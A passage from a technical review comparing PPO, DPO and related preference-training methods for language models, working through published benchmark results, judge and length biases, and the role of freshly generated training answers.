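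The explanation is plausible but fits the UltraFeedback scores poorly. Language models usually solve more arithmetic problems when they write out the steps, but according to Ai2, the GSM8K test included eight examples with chain-of-thought, so every model was shown how to do this. A habit of writing out the steps unprompted should make less difference there than on a test without examples.

All of PPO's gain over DPO in reasoning on UltraFeedback came from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The reasoning score is the average of GSM8K and Big Bench Hard, a set of puzzles, so the Big Bench Hard score can be calculated from the other two. DPO scored 50.9 on reasoning and 50.5 on GSM8K, which implies 51.3 on Big Bench Hard. PPO's implied scores are lower, at 51.0 with the smaller UltraFeedback reward model and 49.8 with the larger one.

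PPO may have made the written steps more accurate or complete, not just more common. Checking this would require counting how often each model wrote out its steps and comparing accuracy on the answers that included them. The paper does not report these counts.

### Chat scores

PPO and DPO differed by an average of 0.1 points in instruction following overall, but PPO led by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 across the five datasets. Its lead was 10.1 points on UltraFeedback and averaged about 1.7 points on the other four.

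On UltraFeedback, PPO led DPO by only 1.6 points in instruction following, which is the average of three benchmarks. Since PPO led by 10.1 points on one of them, its scores on the other two must have been about 5 points lower in total than DPO's. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO also tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1, so the loss was probably on IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions.

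A longer run shows the same conflict. The team trained a policy against the 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model for three passes through the prompts. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose throughout, but its score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, peaked after half a pass, and its score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, peaked after one. A developer who checked only AlpacaEval 2 would have kept training while the model got worse at both.

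Lambert describes the PPO models in Interconnects as "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" despite their high AlpacaEval scores, and warns against trusting that benchmark blindly. The models were talkative even though the AlpacaEval 2 score corrects for length. A comparison with an older model supports his warning. The best 13-billion-parameter PPO model scored 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2, against 21.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model trained with DPO. But the larger model scored 71.5% on GSM8K, against 58.0% for the PPO model, and its overall average was 6.6 points higher.

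PPO's advantage in chat is therefore large by the standard of one automatic judge and doubtful by other measures.

### The Llama 3 runs

The published version of the paper adds a second starting model, Meta's Llama 3 8B. The team fine-tuned it on the Tulu 2 examples, then trained it with DPO and PPO on UltraFeedback, using the settings they had chosen for Llama 2.

| Method | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Overall |
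|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 58.0 | 58.6 | 56.4 | 59.2 | 92.8 | 42.6 | 61.3 |
| DPO | 59.4 | 56.2 | 55.6 | 71.4 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 64.1 |
| PPO, 8B reward model | 59.5 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 69.6 | 91.4 | 56.0 | 64.9 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 58.5 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 72.8 | 91.8 | 55.8 | 65.8 |
| PPO, 70B reward model and mixed prompts | 58.3 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 62.4 | 91.0 | 53.0 | 58.9 |

The paper almost certainly swaps the two names when it describes the trend in these runs as "DPO performing better than PPO". In its table, PPO leads by 0.8 points with the 8-billion-parameter reward model and by 1.7 with the larger one. The quoted sentence also describes the trend as similar to that in the other experiments, where PPO won.

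PPO still led overall with the new starting model, but the lead came from different categories. Its coding lead shrank to 0.3 points with the smaller reward model and became a 0.6-point deficit with the larger one. All the preference-trained models were worse at coding than the SFT model. Instruction-following scores had barely differed on average for Llama 2, but in the closer comparison here, PPO would have trailed DPO overall without this category. It includes both AlpacaEval benchmarks, so PPO's lead may largely reflect the judge's preferences. Only PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model improved on the SFT model in reasoning.

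The last row shows that PPO can fail badly when a developer reuses settings on a new model. With the mixed prompts, training with the same method and reward model left the overall score 2.4 points below the SFT model's, and the reasoning score fell by 18 points. For Llama 2, the same change of prompts had lowered the overall score by 0.4 points.

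## 2024: open-ended chat, where the results disagree

PPO's lead over DPO is least certain in chat. Xu and colleagues found PPO ahead on HH-RLHF, and a team at Nvidia found the same with a much stronger starting model. But two other teams got better results from DPO than from standard PPO on HH-RLHF, and Meta chose DPO for Llama 3. In the Tulu 2.5 experiments, Ivison and colleagues measured an average difference of only 0.1 points between the two methods in instruction following.

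### PPO against DPO on HH-RLHF

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons. For 100 prompts drawn at random from the test set, they asked GPT-4 which of two models' answers was more helpful. Four people also judged each pair of answers. The intervals in the last column assume that the people judged 100 prompts too.

| PPO's opponent | Judge | PPO preferred | Tie | Opponent preferred | PPO's lead | 95% interval for the lead |
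|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | GPT-4 | 42% | 28% | 30% | 12 points | −4 to 28 |
| DPO | People | 45% | 26% | 29% | 16 points | −1 to 33 |
| Iterative DPO | GPT-4 | 36% | 36% | 28% | 8 points | −8 to 24 |
| Iterative DPO | People | 38% | 29% | 33% | 5 points | −11 to 21 |

GPT-4 had to choose one of the two answers. Language models used as judges often favor an answer because of its position, so GPT-4 saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it chose a different answer the second time, the team recorded a tie. In the 28 ties between PPO and DPO, GPT-4's choice therefore depended on the order of the answers or on chance, and the two answers may still have differed in quality.

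To see how uncertain these results are, count each prompt as +1 if the judge prefers PPO, −1 if it prefers DPO and 0 for a tie. If $w$ and $l$ are the shares of wins and losses, the average over $n$ prompts is PPO's lead, $w-l$, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{w+l-(w-l)^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.42+0.30-0.12^2}{100}}\approx 0.084$$

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors, or 16 points, on each side of the lead, and all four intervals include zero. At the same rates of wins and losses, it would take about 190 prompts for the interval around a 12-point lead to exclude zero, and about 1,100 for the 5-point lead over iterative DPO. PPO led in all four comparisons, but they are not independent because they share a single PPO model and probably many of the prompts.

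The human judges' verdicts matched GPT-4's on 60% of the prompts for DPO and 61% for iterative DPO. Random verdicts in the same proportions would have matched on about a third. The human results support PPO's overall lead over DPO, but the human and GPT-4 verdicts often differed on which answer was better.

The separate reward model from the team's tuning tests gave a clearer ranking, with DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718. Iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO, which suggests that freshly generated answers matter in chat. Experiments with online DPO examined this question in 2025.

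However, this judge was not fully independent of the training data. The scores came from OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model*, whose training mix includes a tenth of Anthropic's preference data. DPO learned from the same annotators, so the overlap alone does not favor PPO. But PPO optimizes the score of a reward model, and another reward model trained on some of the same data may make the same mistakes.

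When Xu and colleagues trained on only the "helpful-base" subset of HH-RLHF, PPO scored 0.602 and DPO scored 0.544. DPO kept about a seventh of its original gain over the SFT model, and PPO kept more than a third. Both methods depended on the variety of the preference data, but DPO depended on it more.

### The opposite result on the same data

Two months before the Tsinghua paper, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues published a very different result in *Back to Basics* (2024). To find out whether language models need an algorithm as complicated as PPO, they compared it with REINFORCE, a method from 1992. REINFORCE treats a whole answer as one action and makes it more or less probable according to how far its reward is above or below a baseline.

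In the leave-one-out version, the policy generates several answers to one prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others, so no value model is needed. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the baseline for the last one is 2 and its advantage is +4.

The team trained two starting models on HH-RLHF and one on summaries of Reddit posts. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the chosen answers in the dataset. "Simplified PPO" in the table is PPO without the clip, the probability ratio or the value model's predictions at later tokens.

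| Method | Win rate, Reddit summaries | Win rate, HH-RLHF, Pythia 6.9B | Win rate, HH-RLHF, Llama 7B | Average answer length, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 tokens |
| Simplified PPO | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 tokens |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 tokens |
| REINFORCE, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 tokens |

With Llama 7B, DPO beat PPO by almost 30 points. The test used 1,000 prompts, so random variation in the prompts chosen cannot explain so large a gap.

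The Tsinghua team also compared its models with the chosen answers in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 preferred DPO's answer on 55% of prompts and the chosen answer on 24%. Counting ties as half a win gives DPO 65.5%, close to its 61.9% in *Back to Basics*, and PPO 67.5%, more than twice its 32.0% there. The studies used different versions of Llama and different prompts, but DPO did about equally well in both, so the disagreement is mostly about PPO.

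An average answer of 16.5 tokens is only about a sentence long, which suggests that something went wrong in the earlier PPO run. One possible cause is the way the run estimated advantages. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO earned less reward the more it relied on the value model's predictions at later tokens. Xu and colleagues did not use those predictions, and neither did the simplified PPO, which beat standard PPO by 20 points with Llama 7B but still lost to DPO.

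*MA-RLHF* (2024) also reports that DPO beat standard PPO on HH-RLHF, using Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. On Reddit summaries, DPO did no better than standard PPO. A modified PPO that treats short runs of tokens as single actions beat DPO on both datasets. The DPO runs on HH-RLHF used one fifth of the Tsinghua team's learning rate and one tenth of their $\beta$, so DPO may have been better tuned in this study. Across the three studies, the ranking on HH-RLHF depended on which version of PPO the researchers ran.

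### HelpSteer2-Preference

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia started from a much stronger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained for chat. They mainly wanted to compare ways of training reward models, and then used their best reward model to train policies with PPO and REINFORCE.

The dataset has 6,766 preference pairs for training. Three to five annotators judged most pairs and recorded whether the better answer was slightly better, better or much better, a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3. The team tried three versions of DPO, two of which use this information. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the implicit scores of the chosen and rejected answers, their losses are

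$$L_{\text{regular}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta-m),\qquad L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

Margin DPO pushes for a wider gap between the answers when the preference is strong, while scaled DPO gives such pairs more weight. If the gap is $\Delta=1$ and the preference strength is $m=3$, the model already prefers the right answer, and the loss is 0.31 for standard DPO, 2.13 for margin DPO and 0.94 for scaled DPO.

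The team reported results on three benchmarks, all judged by a version of GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and the judge grades each answer from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 mostly simple requests. Arena Hard has 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena users, more than half of them about programming, so it only partly measures chat. Scores on the last two are win rates against answers from an older GPT-4 model.

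| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7% | 1,729 characters |
| Regular DPO | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% | 1,502 characters |
| Margin DPO | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% | 1,497 characters |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% | 1,515 characters |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8% | 58.6% | 1,843 characters |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6% | 85.0% | 2,200 characters |

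No version of DPO beat PPO or REINFORCE on any benchmark, although scaled DPO tied with PPO on MT-Bench. PPO led the best DPO model by 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, which is about one standard error and could easily be chance. Its 5.7-point lead on Arena Hard is less likely to be chance. All three DPO models scored about 3 points below the starting model on Arena Hard, which is roughly the margin of error.

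REINFORCE beat PPO by 26.4 points on Arena Hard, a much wider margin than PPO had over DPO. Both train on the policy's own answers and used the same reward model, so the choice of online algorithm mattered more here than the choice between PPO and DPO. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO's value model gave biased estimates. REINFORCE generated four times as many answers as PPO in each training step, which may also explain some of the difference.

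### How well Nvidia matched the methods

The Nvidia runs all used the same starting model and prompts, but not the same labels. DPO trained only on the preference pairs, while the reward model for PPO and REINFORCE was first trained to predict annotators' ratings of individual answers and then trained on the pairs.

An additional experiment, based on the older HelpSteer2 ratings, comes closer to giving both methods the same information. The team turned the ratings into pairs for DPO and ran PPO with a reward model trained directly on the ratings. PPO still led on all three benchmarks, scoring 8.71 to DPO's 8.61 on MT-Bench, 38.2% to 32.6% on AlpacaEval 2, and 49.3% to 47.7% on Arena Hard. However, both methods left the model worse on Arena Hard than before training. The weaker reward model also lowered PPO's Arena Hard score by 9.3 points, more than PPO's lead over any DPO model in the main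 experiment.

The tuning was less even. For DPO, the team searched six combinations of settings, from three learning rates and two KL penalty strengths. For PPO, it searched 75, from five learning rates, five KL penalty strengths and three batch sizes, because PPO was more sensitive to its settings. PPO also had a second round of training, which started from the best model of the first round and used it as the new reference model. REINFORCE, with only eight combinations searched, did far better than PPO.

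The team used MT-Bench to choose which version of each model to keep, so those scores are probably too high. PPO may have benefited most, because the team saved a PPO version every two steps and a DPO version only every ten. The other two benchmarks are therefore better evidence. DPO took 16 hours on an eight-GPU machine, PPO took 50 and REINFORCE took 64, not counting the reward model.

### What the Llama 3 and Tulu 3 teams found

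*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the opposite conclusion about PPO. Meta's researchers explored PPO and similar methods but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests how well models follow explicit instructions. The paper gives no scores, settings or model sizes for this comparison, so readers can't tell how closely the researchers matched the methods or how well they tuned PPO.

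Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds and collected new human preferences in each. DPO mainly used the latest batches, in which people compared answers from the best models of earlier rounds. Unlike ordinary offline DPO, this is close to iterative DPO with human judges, and it removes much of the distribution shift that hurt DPO in the Tsinghua experiments.

Meta also added a term to the DPO loss that rewards the model for keeping the chosen answers probable, since ordinary DPO can make them less probable. It left formatting tokens out of the loss because they appear in both the chosen and rejected answers, so DPO would push their probabilities up and down at once. Before DPO in each round, a reward model picked the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt for supervised fine-tuning. The model had therefore already learned from a reward model before DPO, which may have left PPO less to add.

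In a first trial for its next project, *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute trained an early Tulu 3 model on UltraFeedback, with PPO settings from Tulu 2.5. The scores are averages over many skills, so they are only indirect evidence about chat.

| Method | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 55.7 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
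| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Neither standard DPO nor PPO improved on the SFT model, but length-normalised DPO did in two of its six runs. Standard DPO adds up the log-probability ratios of all the tokens in an answer, so the implicit score of a long answer can change more than that of a short one. The normalised version divides the sum by the number of tokens, which is why its values of $\beta$, from 2 to 15, are so much larger than the usual 0.1. For an answer of 250 tokens, a $\beta$ of 5 has the same effect as 0.02 in standard DPO.

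The best run was 1.8 points ahead of PPO, but part of that lead comes from trying more settings. With the learning rate and $\beta$ unchanged, training for one pass over the data instead of three raised length-normalised DPO from 53.4 to 57.3. Standard DPO was run only once, with three passes, so it might also have improved with one.

Later in the project, the team ran what it calls a controlled comparison. It trained a reward model on a mixture of preference data it had used for DPO, and ran PPO on the prompts from that mixture. Across runs with four KL penalties and two learning-rate schedules, PPO's average scores were close to DPO's but slightly lower. The team trained the reward model only once, without trying to improve it, and writes that more tuning or compute might well have helped PPO. A PPO run took 28 hours on two machines and a DPO run took 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times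 as much machine time. The team chose DPO for learning from preferences and kept PPO for a final stage, in which a program checks answers to mathematics problems and responses to precise instructions.

This second trial is much better evidence than Meta's one-sentence account, because the team used the same prompts and preference data for both methods and described its settings. The team had a working PPO recipe from Tulu 2.5, but without further tuning it could not reproduce even a small lead over DPO on a new model.

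### Why the margins vary so much

A judge may favour the same responses as the reward model that trained the policy. Wang and colleagues compared their reward model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data seem to include GPT-4's judgements. On difficult pairs labelled by people, the two models' accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points. On pairs labelled by GPT-4, the Skywork model was 11 to 19 points more accurate. Reward models can evidently learn preferences particular to GPT-4, which is consistent with PPO's high AlpacaEval 2 scores in Tulu 2.5. This is less of a concern for the Nvidia results, because people labelled their data.

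Many judges and reward models favour long answers. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) reports that this bias is widespread among reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula. GPT-4 has the same bias, so a policy that learns to write more can score higher in both training and testing. DPO can benefit too. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024), DPO's improvement was larger on the original AlpacaEval than on a version that compares answers of similar length.

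AlpacaEval 2 reduces this problem with a statistical correction introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). A regression model estimates how the difference in length affects the judge's choices, then predicts what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been the same length. Xu and colleagues did not correct for length in their GPT-4 comparisons.

In the main Nvidia experiment, the six models rank in the same order on Arena Hard as they do by answer length, from margin DPO at the bottom to REINFORCE at the top. DPO shortened the answers, perhaps because annotators were instructed to penalise unnecessary detail and to prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. PPO and REINFORCE lengthened them, although their reward model was trained on the same annotators' preferences.

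Length cannot fully explain these results. REINFORCE also led by a wide margin on AlpacaEval 2 after correcting for length, and Llama 3.1 405B Instruct scored 69.3% on Arena Hard with shorter answers than the 70B model. But a large gain in chat scores does not necessarily mean the model is more capable. REINFORCE raised the Arena Hard score by 29.3 points, while accuracy fell from 91.6% to 90.9% on school mathematics and rose from 82.2% to 82.4% on a test of general knowledge.

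The strength of the starting model also matters. Training on UltraFeedback improved Tulu 2 13B by more than 4 points with either method, but did not improve the early Tulu 3 model with standard DPO or PPO. The two projects used different benchmarks, but the most likely reason is that the newer model could already write answers as good as those in the dataset. When neither method improves a model, comparing them provides little evidence about which learns better from preferences.

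A strong starting model can also put offline DPO at a disadvantage. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had already been through six rounds of DPO at Meta when Nvidia trained it on a few thousand pairs of answers that the model had not written. If both answers in a pair are worse than what the model would write itself, learning to prefer one of them may not help. PPO and REINFORCE can still reinforce the best of the model's own answers.

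## 2025: whether fresh answers explain the gap

PPO's lead in 2024 has two possible causes. PPO's update rule may make better use of the judgements, or any method may learn more from *fresh* answers, written by the current model or a slightly older version. If freshness is the cause, DPO should catch up when it trains on fresh answers, and PPO should lose its lead without them.

Earlier results had already hinted that fresh answers matter. Iterative DPO had closed much of the gap with PPO in the Tsinghua chat experiment. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) cites earlier work in which PPO, restricted to a fixed set of answers, performed about as well as offline DPO.

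*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) describes a cleaner test on summaries of Reddit posts. Offline and online DPO started from the same SFT model and used the same settings and number of updates, but trained on different summaries. A reward model trained on the original preference pairs labelled the new summaries, so online DPO had no extra human judgements to learn from. It still achieved higher win rates than offline DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge. Online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second offline pass did.

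### Refreshing the answers at different rates

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, asked how fresh the answers need to be. They started every main run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A separate copy of the model, the generator, produced the training answers, and they replaced it with the latest policy every $s$ updates. Setting $s=1$ gives online DPO, never replacing the generator gives offline DPO, and anything in between is semi-online DPO. For comparison, they ran GRPO with a generator that was always up to date.

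Even offline DPO therefore trained on the starting model's own answers, whereas the answers in the 2024 comparisons on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback came from other models. Meta's experiment excludes that initial mismatch between the answers and the policy, and measures only the mismatch that develops as the policy changes during training.

For mathematics, the team used problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection with reference answers. They checked the final answers with a program called Math-Verify, which treats 2/4 and 0.5 as equal. The chosen answer was a random one of the model's correct attempts, and the rejected answer was a random one of its incorrect attempts. The team skipped problems where the attempts were all correct or all wrong. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from such problems either, because every advantage is zero.

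Chat prompts have no reference answers, so a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored several answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. GRPO used the scores directly. The prompts were 1,000 real requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

### Results in mathematics

The table shows accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on 1,980 NuminaMath problems held out from training. Each model answered every problem 50 times. Standard errors are in brackets.

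| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% (1.6) | 33.9% (0.6) |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% (1.6) | 36.4% (0.6) |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% (1.2) | 39.3% (0.4) |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% (1.1) | 39.4% (0.5) |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% (1.2) | 39.6% (0.5) |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% (1.3) | 38.8% (0.5) |

Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on Math500, a little over half of online DPO's 11.3. The 5-point difference between them is about 2.5 times its standard error, and the 3.2-point difference on NuminaMath is about four times its standard error. The four methods with refreshed answers are too close to rank. These standard errors do not include variation between training runs, which could be larger.

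The answers did not have to be very fresh. When the generator was refreshed every 100 updates, with 64 examples per update, it stayed the same for 6,400 examples, yet the trained model did as well as with online DPO. Less frequent refreshes can reduce training costs because a developer can generate all the answers for an interval in parallel while training continues.

In the mathematics runs, however, the team also updated the reference model along with the generator for online and semi-online DPO, while offline DPO kept its original reference model. Some of the 5-point difference may come from updating the reference model, which had also helped PPO in the Tsinghua programming runs.

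### Results in chat

The reference model stayed fixed in the chat runs, so this comparison doesn't have the same problem. The AlpacaEval 2 scores below come from an older GPT-4 judge, and the Arena Hard scores come from GPT-4o.

| Method | Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.2% | 38.2 |
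| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO scored 29.9 points below online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 points below it on Arena Hard. GRPO scored lower than online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but higher on Arena Hard, so neither update rule was clearly better. Fresh answers seem to have mattered more on Arena Hard than in mathematics, because refreshing them every ten updates closed only about two fifths of the Arena Hard gap between offline and online DPO.

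Online DPO may also have benefited from seeing more answers. The chat runs lasted 1,500 updates of 32 examples each, or about 48 passes through the 1,000 prompts. If the team generated the offline answers only once, as its description of offline training suggests, offline DPO reused the same pairs on every pass while online DPO received new ones. This objection applies less to the Reddit experiment because its main offline run made only one pass.

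Online DPO on chat prompts alone improved chat scores but lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. A model trained on chat and mathematics together scored 57.3% on Math500 and also did better at chat than the model trained on chat alone.

### Why online DPO and GRPO performed alike

In the mathematics runs, the two methods made almost the same updates. The gradient $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is the direction to move the model's parameters to make answer $y$ more probable. For a given problem, $C$ is the average of these gradients over the correct answers, and $W$ is the average over the wrong ones.

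Online DPO refreshed its reference model at every step, so the policy and the reference model were identical whenever it calculated an update. Both implicit scores were then zero, and the weight on each pair was exactly one half. Averaged over the random choice of pair, the DPO update for the problem is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,(C-W)$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If a share $p$ of $n$ answers is correct, a correct answer has an advantage of $1-p$ and a wrong one $-p$. Leaving aside the very weak KL penalty, the GRPO update adds up to

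$$np(1-p)\,C-n(1-p)p\,W=np(1-p)\,(C-W)$$

GRPO and DPO have the same direction and differ only in how they weight problems. With eight answers per problem, GRPO gives a problem a weight of 2 if four answers are correct and 0.875 if only one is, while DPO gives both problems equal weight.

In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that GRPO succeeds because it implicitly contrasts answers, as DPO does. Others had attributed its success to the accurate advantage estimates that large groups give. Further tests by Lanchantin and colleagues fit this view. DPO's results did not change substantially when they paired every correct answer with every wrong one, or when they added GRPO's loss to DPO's.

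The algebra therefore predicts the near-tie in mathematics, and the result has limited bearing on PPO. This version of GRPO has no value model, and because it made one update per batch, the clip and the probability ratio had no effect. Meta's experiment could not have shown any advantage that PPO gets from those parts.

### Instability and collapsing answers

Online DPO was harder to run than offline DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues report that training often diverged suddenly. In chat, refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable to use.

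In mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed made online DPO's answers become very short, and accuracy on the validation problems fell. At the start of training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct than its longer ones, so the chosen answers tended to be short. Training amplified this pattern until the answers left out necessary reasoning. With a regularly refreshed reference model, answers gradually became longer. Chat answers also became longer because the reward model tends to score longer answers higher, so the team selected the version with the best length-adjusted reward.

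The team reduced the sudden failures by changing a setting in Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size plus a small constant, $\epsilon$. If a parameter's gradient stays at 0.00001, the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ gives a step of almost the full learning rate, while the team's value for mathematics, $10^{-4}$, gives a step of 9% of that rate. A larger $\epsilon$ therefore prevents gradients that are mostly noise from causing large changes to the model.

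In mathematics, the output of models trained with online DPO, semi-online DPO or GRPO also became much less varied, with probability concentrated on fewer possible next tokens. Rewarding variety directly did not reliably prevent this.

### PPO against iterative DPO in mathematics

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared PPO itself with iterative DPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on NuminaMath problems and used a program to check the answers. They also tested RAFT, which generates several answers, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the model to imitate them. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT. The scores are average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

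| Method | Math500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.3% | 11.0% | 18.6% | 23.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 76.0% | 31.2% | 39.3% | 48.8% |
| RAFT | 77.4% | 40.8% | 38.6% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 79.0% | 39.3% | 39.1% | 52.5% |
| REINFORCE | 80.1% | 40.7% | 40.9% | 53.9% |
| RAFT++ | 80.2% | 44.9% | 43.3% | 56.1% |
| GRPO | 81.3% | 45.5% | 42.2% | 56.3% |

PPO beat iterative DPO by 3.7 points on average, but most of that gap came from Minerva Math, and the two were level on OlympiadBench. Both methods more than doubled the starting model's average. GRPO beat PPO by as much as PPO beat iterative DPO, so the choice between PPO and DPO was not the most important one here.

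This is the best controlled of the direct comparisons in mathematics, because the team says it tuned every method fully. But iterative DPO ran on separate code from an earlier project, RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1*, so differences in implementation could account for some of the gap.

In that project, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model with a rule-based reward. PPO averaged 51.8% over five benchmarks and iterative DPO 47.0%. Much of this lead comes from AIME 2024, an olympiad qualifying exam with only 30 problems, of which PPO solved 13 and DPO 8. Without AIME, the lead shrinks from 4.8 points to 1.9. Iterative DPO also reached 51.8% when it started from a model already fine-tuned on example solutions. PPO had no such warm-up, so the tie doesn't show that the methods are equal. The starting point did, however, make as much difference as the method.

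### Signs that the update rule still matters

In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, RAFT nearly matched PPO, even though it has no preference pairs, value model or penalty for wrong answers. Just imitating fresh correct answers therefore accounts for most of the improvement. But the update rule mattered too, since RAFT++ scored 3.8 points higher than RAFT with the same kind of training answers. The clip was essential to that gain, because with the probability ratio alone the model did worse than with plain RAFT. The clip could take effect because these runs made several updates from each batch.

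Liu and colleagues go further and argue that the right loss can make fresh answers unnecessary. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, they first found the usual gap in following instructions, with the online versions of DPO, GRPO and a third method achieving win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. They then changed the losses by regularly replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and by clipping each token's log-probability ratio before it entered the loss. With these changes, training on the same offline answers closed the gap. In mathematics, a modified GRPO worked equally well with answers sampled up to 64 times less often.

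Their explanation comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities. They argue that clipping imitates those misjudgements and so makes the model more useful to people. The results hold even if this is wrong. A simpler explanation is that both changes keep old data from pushing the policy too far, which would also explain why they help in mathematics, where a program rather than a person checks the answers.

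The method matches online training only if the starting model already assigns the offline answers fairly high probability. Old answers can evidently replace fresh ones when they resemble what the model would write. This fits Meta's finding that a generator 100 updates out of date was good enough in mathematics. Fresh answers and a more cautious update rule both seem to be ways of avoiding distribution shift.

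### Why iterative DPO failed on code

These results are hard to reconcile with the 2024 programming runs, in which Xu and colleagues found that Code Llama trained with iterative DPO performed worse than its SFT model "even with a nearly perfect annotator". Several differences between those runs and Meta's experiment could explain the discrepancy.

One difference between the experiments is how often the model generated new answers. On APPS, DPO made a single pass over 5,000 problems, fewer than the 6,400 examples between refreshes in Meta's slowest semi-online run. If the model generated all its programs before that pass, the run was closer to Meta's offline condition, even though it was called "iterative". But offline DPO still improved Llama in mathematics, so old answers can explain why DPO trailed PPO on code, but not why it made the model worse.

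The preference pairs also differed, since the Tsinghua team fell back on dataset solutions as chosen answers when the model's own programs failed. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, analysed a similar case, with fixed chosen answers and rejected ones freshly sampled from the policy. When $\beta$ is small, the weight on each pair stays near one half, and the rejected answers contribute the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over everything the policy writes. That average is zero:

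$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

DPO then trains the model only towards the chosen answers, so it becomes almost the same as supervised fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues confirmed this with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. This form of online DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 79.7% on school mathematics, while fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone gave 35.8% and 79.5%.

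The same is roughly true of a model that fails nearly every attempt at a problem, because its failed programs are close to a random sample of its output. On the hardest APPS problems, DPO was probably doing little more than imitating dataset solutions, which would remove its advantage over the SFT model but shouldn't cause a decline. But the cancellation works only while the rejected programs are fresh. Once they are old, DPO keeps lowering the probability of programs the policy may no longer write, and the loss does not control which outputs gain that probability. Meta's team avoided the issue by skipping problems the model never solved.

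The training settings may also have contributed. Both teams used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and $\beta=0.1$ for this kind of task. If the Tsinghua team kept Adam's usual $\epsilon$, its updates would have been larger than Meta's wherever gradients were small, which would fit DPO's deterioration during training.

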